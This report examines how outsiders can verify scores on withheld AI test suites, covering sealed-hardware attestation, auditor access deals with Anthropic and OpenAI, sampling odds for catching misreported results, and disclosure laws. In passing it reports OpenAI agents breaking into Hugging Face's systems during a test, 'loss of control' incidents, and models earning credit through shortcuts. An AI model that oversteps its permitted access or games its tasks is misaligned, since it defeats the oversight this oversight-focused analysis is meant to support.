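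A matching hash shows that two files are identical, so even harmless changes break the match. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress their model to fit it into the enclave, and the compressed version answered 51.4% of exam questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the original. Their system can prove that one model is a compressed copy of the other, but not that the two behave alike. A shop's AI assistant also depends on the shop's instructions and any filters around the model, so an audit of the weights alone would miss a fault in either.

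The attestations depend on the chip makers. If the secrets in a chip leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys behind its certificates, attestations become worthless. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on enclaves, including ones that infer secrets from a chip's side effects or interfere with its memory. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence also depends on an up-to-date list of approved software, since an old list could still approve a version with a known vulnerability. Running the test on chips from several makers lets readers choose which maker to trust, but it also puts the test's confidential data in more places, and breaking any one chip is enough to expose it.

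Finally, the output can reveal what the enclave hides. A test program that could write its own report could hide pieces of the weights in it. Reports can also reveal the tests to the developer, which learns much more from a separate verdict on each of 40 items than from the total alone. Even totals reveal individual verdicts if the developer can add or remove one item at a time and compare the totals, much as it could try one new answer at a time on CritPt's grading server. The parties therefore have to limit the number of runs as well as the contents of each report.

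### When the developer holds both the model and the tests

In the kettle example, the developer already has the withheld complaints, so an enclave that hid them from the developer would achieve nothing. The shop wants its records protected from everyone else, and outsiders want assurance that the announced score is real. The pilot was not designed for this situation, but two changes could adapt it. No developer appears to have tried either, so their benefits and weaknesses are inferred from the published designs.

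The first change is an attested run over a list of test items the developer has already committed to. Before the run, the developer would publish the number of items, the pass threshold and the number of attempts, along with hashes of the list, the weights, the harness and the grader. The enclave would load the files, stop if any hash differed, run every item and release only the number of passes. The attestation would link that number to the published hashes. Outsiders would still need to read the harness and grading code, or have someone they trust read it, because the hashes would match even if the program always reported success.

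The developer would also have to announce each enclave run in a public log before starting it. In PySyft's procedure, whoever hosts the enclave can switch it off, and a developer that saw a bad result before anyone else could suppress it and try again. A log would expose unfinished and unreported enclave runs, but not practice runs elsewhere, because the developer has the model and the tests and can run them on its own computers as often as it likes. Engineers need practice runs to confirm a fix, but a high score after them is weak evidence that the model handles similar complaints well.

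The second change addresses this by having customers supply the tests. The shop would report the kettle failure to the developer as usual, then write a variation about a toaster and send it only to the enclave. The developer could repair the fault but could not train on the test. A small shop is unlikely to check an attestation itself, so a trade association or auditor might do it for the shop. To withdraw consent, the shop would simply not send the test next time.

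Customers can write bad tests too, and a competitor posing as a customer might do so deliberately. The enclave could reject some of these automatically by requiring each customer to include a correct answer that passes the grader, and by accepting only tests that the old model fails at least once. These checks would exclude impossible and trivial tests. They would not catch a test in which a shop insists on a wrong answer about its own policy, so a person would still have to read a sample.

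| Claim | Attested run over the developer's list | Attested run over customers' tests |
|---|---|---|
| The items exist | Proved, with their number | Proved, with their number |
| The items were fixed beforehand | Proved | Proved if customers submit them before the run |
| The items are sound | Not proved | Partly, through automatic checks |
| The items are representative | Not proved | Not proved, since few customers may take part |
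| The developer ran this model | Proved for the weights, but not for the product | The same |
| The score is correct | Proved for the counting, but not for the grader's judgement | The same |
| The developer dropped no failing item | Proved from the commitment onwards | Proved for accepted items, if the log also counts rejections |

Neither arrangement shows whether the tests are representative, but outsiders could learn something about this by querying the withheld list. EleutherAI, a research group, and OpenMined have demonstrated a system that lets evaluators query a developer's private training data without seeing it. NIST, the US standards agency, has also announced work with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both AI developers and the owners of sensitive data. With a similar system, an outsider could find out how many customers the 40 complaints came from, how many concern refunds,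 and how many are near-copies of each other. The system would have to block very narrow queries, because someone who asked about kettles, then a three-week delay, then a 14-day limit might soon work out which shop had complained.

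## Outside auditors and the law: who may see the withheld part

An enclave can prove that a model passed 38 of 40 secret tests, but someone still has to read the tests to know whether they are good. An auditor could read them in confidence and publish a judgement without publishing the tests.

Few outsiders have had such access. In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic showed METR unredacted samples from alignment tests it had run on its Claude 4 models. METR also asked the company to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions its review depended on, but could not publish the answers.

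### Promises and negotiations

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work in their offices. Reuters reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

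At the end of September, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work. Evaluators published their minimum conditions in a letter that more than 200 researchers have signed. The conditions are that evaluators control their findings, have broad access and are protected from retaliation.

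The private talks went less smoothly. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets, or that evaluators would carry information to a rival. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators work. Another would have stopped evaluators from working at two competing companies at the same time.

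Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose that it made major redactions.

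These replies are compatible with much of what the anonymous sources described, because a company that never edits a conclusion can still remove the evidence that would persuade a reader to believe it.

### What the companies have agreed to

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the three levels of access that Anthropic is developing.

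| Level | What the evaluator can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, which studies biological risks) | A narrow question | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Anything except what Anthropic redacts; it may challenge redactions publicly |
| Third (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can | Much the same as the second level |

Even METR may not see customer data, so the most trusted auditor could be unable to read the conversation behind a test made from a complaint, such as the kettle item. The developer could show an auditor the version with an invented name and order number, but the auditor could not then check whether the redaction had removed the cause of the failure. A developer that asks the shop for consent should therefore also ask whether auditors may see the original conversation.

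On 5 November, METR published its first assessment from inside Anthropic, which examined how fast the company's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the pace had probably about doubled. It also said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The assessment nevertheless gave readers something they could not have learned from Anthropic's own report. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed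 readers better than "less than two". The public statement was accurate, but only someone who had read the private report could tell how close the figure was to the threshold. Similarly, if a company announces only that a model met a 95% pass threshold, readers cannot tell how close the model's score was to 95%.

OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is closer to an audit of a withheld test suite. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study, starting in early December 2026, of the private tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce will examine the scope and quality of selected tests, many transcripts from past runs, and a few models. It can request more access, and will publicly report what it requested and anything OpenAI refused.

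OpenAI also plans a second study in 2027. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI as saying that the study would include information on how test results inform release decisions. That information could show whether a pass threshold exists and whether OpenAI makes exceptions to it, which its published system cards do not show.

Transluce itself says the pilot's access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that none of OpenAI's four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

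### Four checks on a withheld suite

An auditor with access to the 40 complaints and expertise in returns policies could check whether the expected answers are right, whether the grader would accept "two weeks", and whether ten of the items are the same complaint in different words. The auditor could also compare the items with the developer's complaint records to see which kinds of failure never became tests.

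An auditor could check the scores by rerunning a sample of the tests, but would also need the original transcripts, because results can differ between runs by chance. The transcripts would show whether the developer had counted a wrong answer, such as "30 days", as a pass. If the recorded answer is correct, several new runs can show whether the model passed by luck.

The auditor also has to check the log of removed items. In the earlier example, the developer deleted seven failed complaints, few enough for the auditor to read in full, along with the reason for each removal.

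Finally, the auditor could compare the tested model with the one on sale. Inside the company, the auditor would check that the hash of the weights in the test record matches the hash of the weights in use, then compare the instructions and filters around them. An auditor without access to the production system could rerun some items through the public service, which would reveal only large differences. Attestation from sealed hardware would give stronger proof.

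Transluce's published terms cover part of this work. Its staff can read selected tests and transcripts, and can run some of their own tests on the available models. The terms do not mention a log of removed tests. They bar Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but this restriction does not apply to models that customers use.

### How many results to check

Suppose the developer has misreported four of its 40 results, and an auditor checks ten results at random. The chance that the check finds at least one of the four is:

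1 − (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 70%

The fraction is the chance that all four misreported results are among the 30 the auditor does not check. That chance is 30 out of 40 for the first misreported result, 29 out of 39 for the second if the first is unchecked, and so on.

| Misreported results among 40 | Chance that a check of 10 finds at least one | Chance that a check of 20 finds at least one |
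|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 44% | 76% |
| 4 | 70% | 95% |
| 6 | 85% | 99% |

In this example, the developer's model passed 32 of the 40 complaints and needed 38, so the developer would have to report six failures as passes to fake a pass. A check of ten results would have about one chance in seven of missing all six.

A check that finds no errors is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if nine of the 40 results were wrong, a check of ten would miss them all about 5% of the time. For leaked addresses and other severe failures, even a single false pass matters. The auditor would have to check 38 of the 40 results to have a 95% chance of finding it, so it makes more sense to check them all.

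Sampling is more useful for large suites, because the number of checks needed depends mainly on the proportion of wrong results. If 400 of 4,000 results were wrong, ten checks would have a 65% chance of finding at least one, almost as high as if four of 40 were wrong.

These figures assume that the auditor chooses the items, that the developer cannot change the records after learning the choice, and that the auditor recognises a misreported result. If the developer selects the ten items, the calculation does not apply.

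### From access to evidence

Two proposals from January 2026 would define "access" more precisely. Because outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate, Brundage et al. (2026) propose four levels of assurance. These range from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous checking designed to withstand deception by the company.

The other proposal, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describes three levels of access for evaluators. At the lowest, they can only query the model and get minimal information about it. The middle level gives them partial access to its internal workings and substantial information, and the highest gives full access and comprehensive information. But an evaluator might receive a model's weights without seeing the developer's tests, so an agreement about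 a withheld suite should explicitly grant access to the items, transcripts and removal log.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to ensure that evaluators' results are useful once companies have let them in. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack illustrates the difficulty. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after noticing gaps in the data. If they had stopped after two days, they would have missed some of the relevant records despite having access to OpenAI.

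The investigators also had too much material to read, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI. With 40 short complaints, people could avoid this problem by reading them all themselves.

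OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that an evaluator's report state what claim the test supports, which model, harness and safeguards the evaluator tested, and how many attempts and how much computing the model was allowed. The report should also explain how the evaluator looked for contamination, broken items, and shortcuts that earn credit without doing the task. In one example from the playbook, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after reviewers disqualified successes that came from shortcuts.

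Following this advice would give readers some of the information that a bare score leaves out, and OpenAI's preference for private or newly written tests supports withholding some items. But OpenAI allows details to be limited for security and confidentiality, and its list does not include the number of items or a record of deletions. Readers of a report that met all its recommendations might still not learn that seven failed tests based on complaints had been deleted.

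A sound audit also has limits that better access cannot remove. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, says it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the test's specific settings. An auditor can confirm that a model passed tests based on 38 customer complaints without knowing how it will treat other customers.

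### Payment and the choice of auditor

An auditor paid by the developer has a reason to avoid displeasing it. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, although Anthropic gave METR free use of its models. Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI either, but OpenAI covers its computing costs.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is more problematic. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly to evaluate it, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. In their public letter, the evaluators argue that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Because of the joint group, Accenture could lose more than the fee for one audit if it quarrels with Anthropic.

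An auditor that refuses payment can still depend on the developer's goodwill. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside. METR and Redwood stood by the findings of their Hugging Face report, but said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted it. Readers could not have known about this pressure if METR and Redwood had not disclosed it.

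Developers currently choose their auditors. At OpenAI, each member of Transluce's team also needs the company's approval and may be screened for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable for people who will read confidential material, but the power to reject individuals can also discourage critics from applying. Outsiders cannot tell whether the screening was reasonable or discouraged critics unless the auditor reports the rejections.

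Control over conversations with staff also matters, since an employee may know that engineers deleted a test because the model kept failing it, even if the log lists another reason. If OpenAI staff whom the company hasn't approved in advance contact Apollo Research, another of the four assessors, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal, according to the terms that thezvi quotes.

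Employees may also hesitate to talk because they fear dismissal. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

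A developer could reduce these problems by paying into a common fund and letting an independent body assign the auditor. The auditor would still need the developer's cooperation, but the developer could no longer reward a lenient firm with the next contract.

### What a developer may redact

The companies have a legitimate case for confidentiality. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that details of the company's computing and training are commercially sensitive. Developers also owe a duty of confidentiality to customers who submit complaints, and they cannot waive it for the sake of openness.

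The same passage can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of a risk. When the developer decides what to redact, readers have to trust the party under examination. The recent agreements limit this power. OpenAI may not ask Apollo for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and both Apollo and Transluce may say publicly when redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee oversees OpenAI but belongs to the same organisation, so it cannot replace an outside reader.

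Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Such a delay is reasonable if it has a fixed time limit.

For the kettle suite, confidentiality would justify removing the conversation and the shop's instructions from an auditor's report, but not the number of items, the score, the pass threshold or the number of deletions.

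### What the law requires developers to show

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results, and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The statute does not require developers to publish the test items.

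A developer may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The public has no right to read that information, but keeping it makes a later investigation possible. A developer that tests its models on customer complaints could voluntarily follow the same rule for deleted items, where the customer's consent permits.

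The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to exposing withheld tests. Developers that sign it must send a Model Report to the European Commission's AI Office when they put a model that poses systemic risks on the market. The report includes evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Officials can therefore read part of a test suite that is withheld from the public. The public receives at most a summary of the report, from which the developer may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

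Five samples give an official some idea of a test but aren't enough to verify its score. If four of 40 results were wrong, a random selection of five would include at least one wrong result only 43% of the time. The developer also chooses the samples, so the AI Office has to either trust that the choice was random or request enough material to check.

Illinois's SB 315 uses annual audits instead. How much an auditor learns about withheld tests depends on the scope of the audit. An auditor checking only whether a company followed its own safety procedures can confirm that the tests were run without having to judge any items, but one checking whether the reported results are accurate needs the items, the transcripts and the removal log. Either way, the audit requirement alone would not entitle the public to see a test or its result.

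The California and EU rules are also aimed at much more serious harms than a mistaken refund. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The EU code covers systemic risks such as large cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. A developer could therefore comply with both without showing anyone the 40 complaints.

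A lawsuit can give outsiders access to records that these reporting duties do not cover. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court can order a company to give relevant internal records to the other side, often on condition that they stay confidential. California's lawyers might then read tests that OpenAI has withheld from the public, but only if those tests are relevant to the case.
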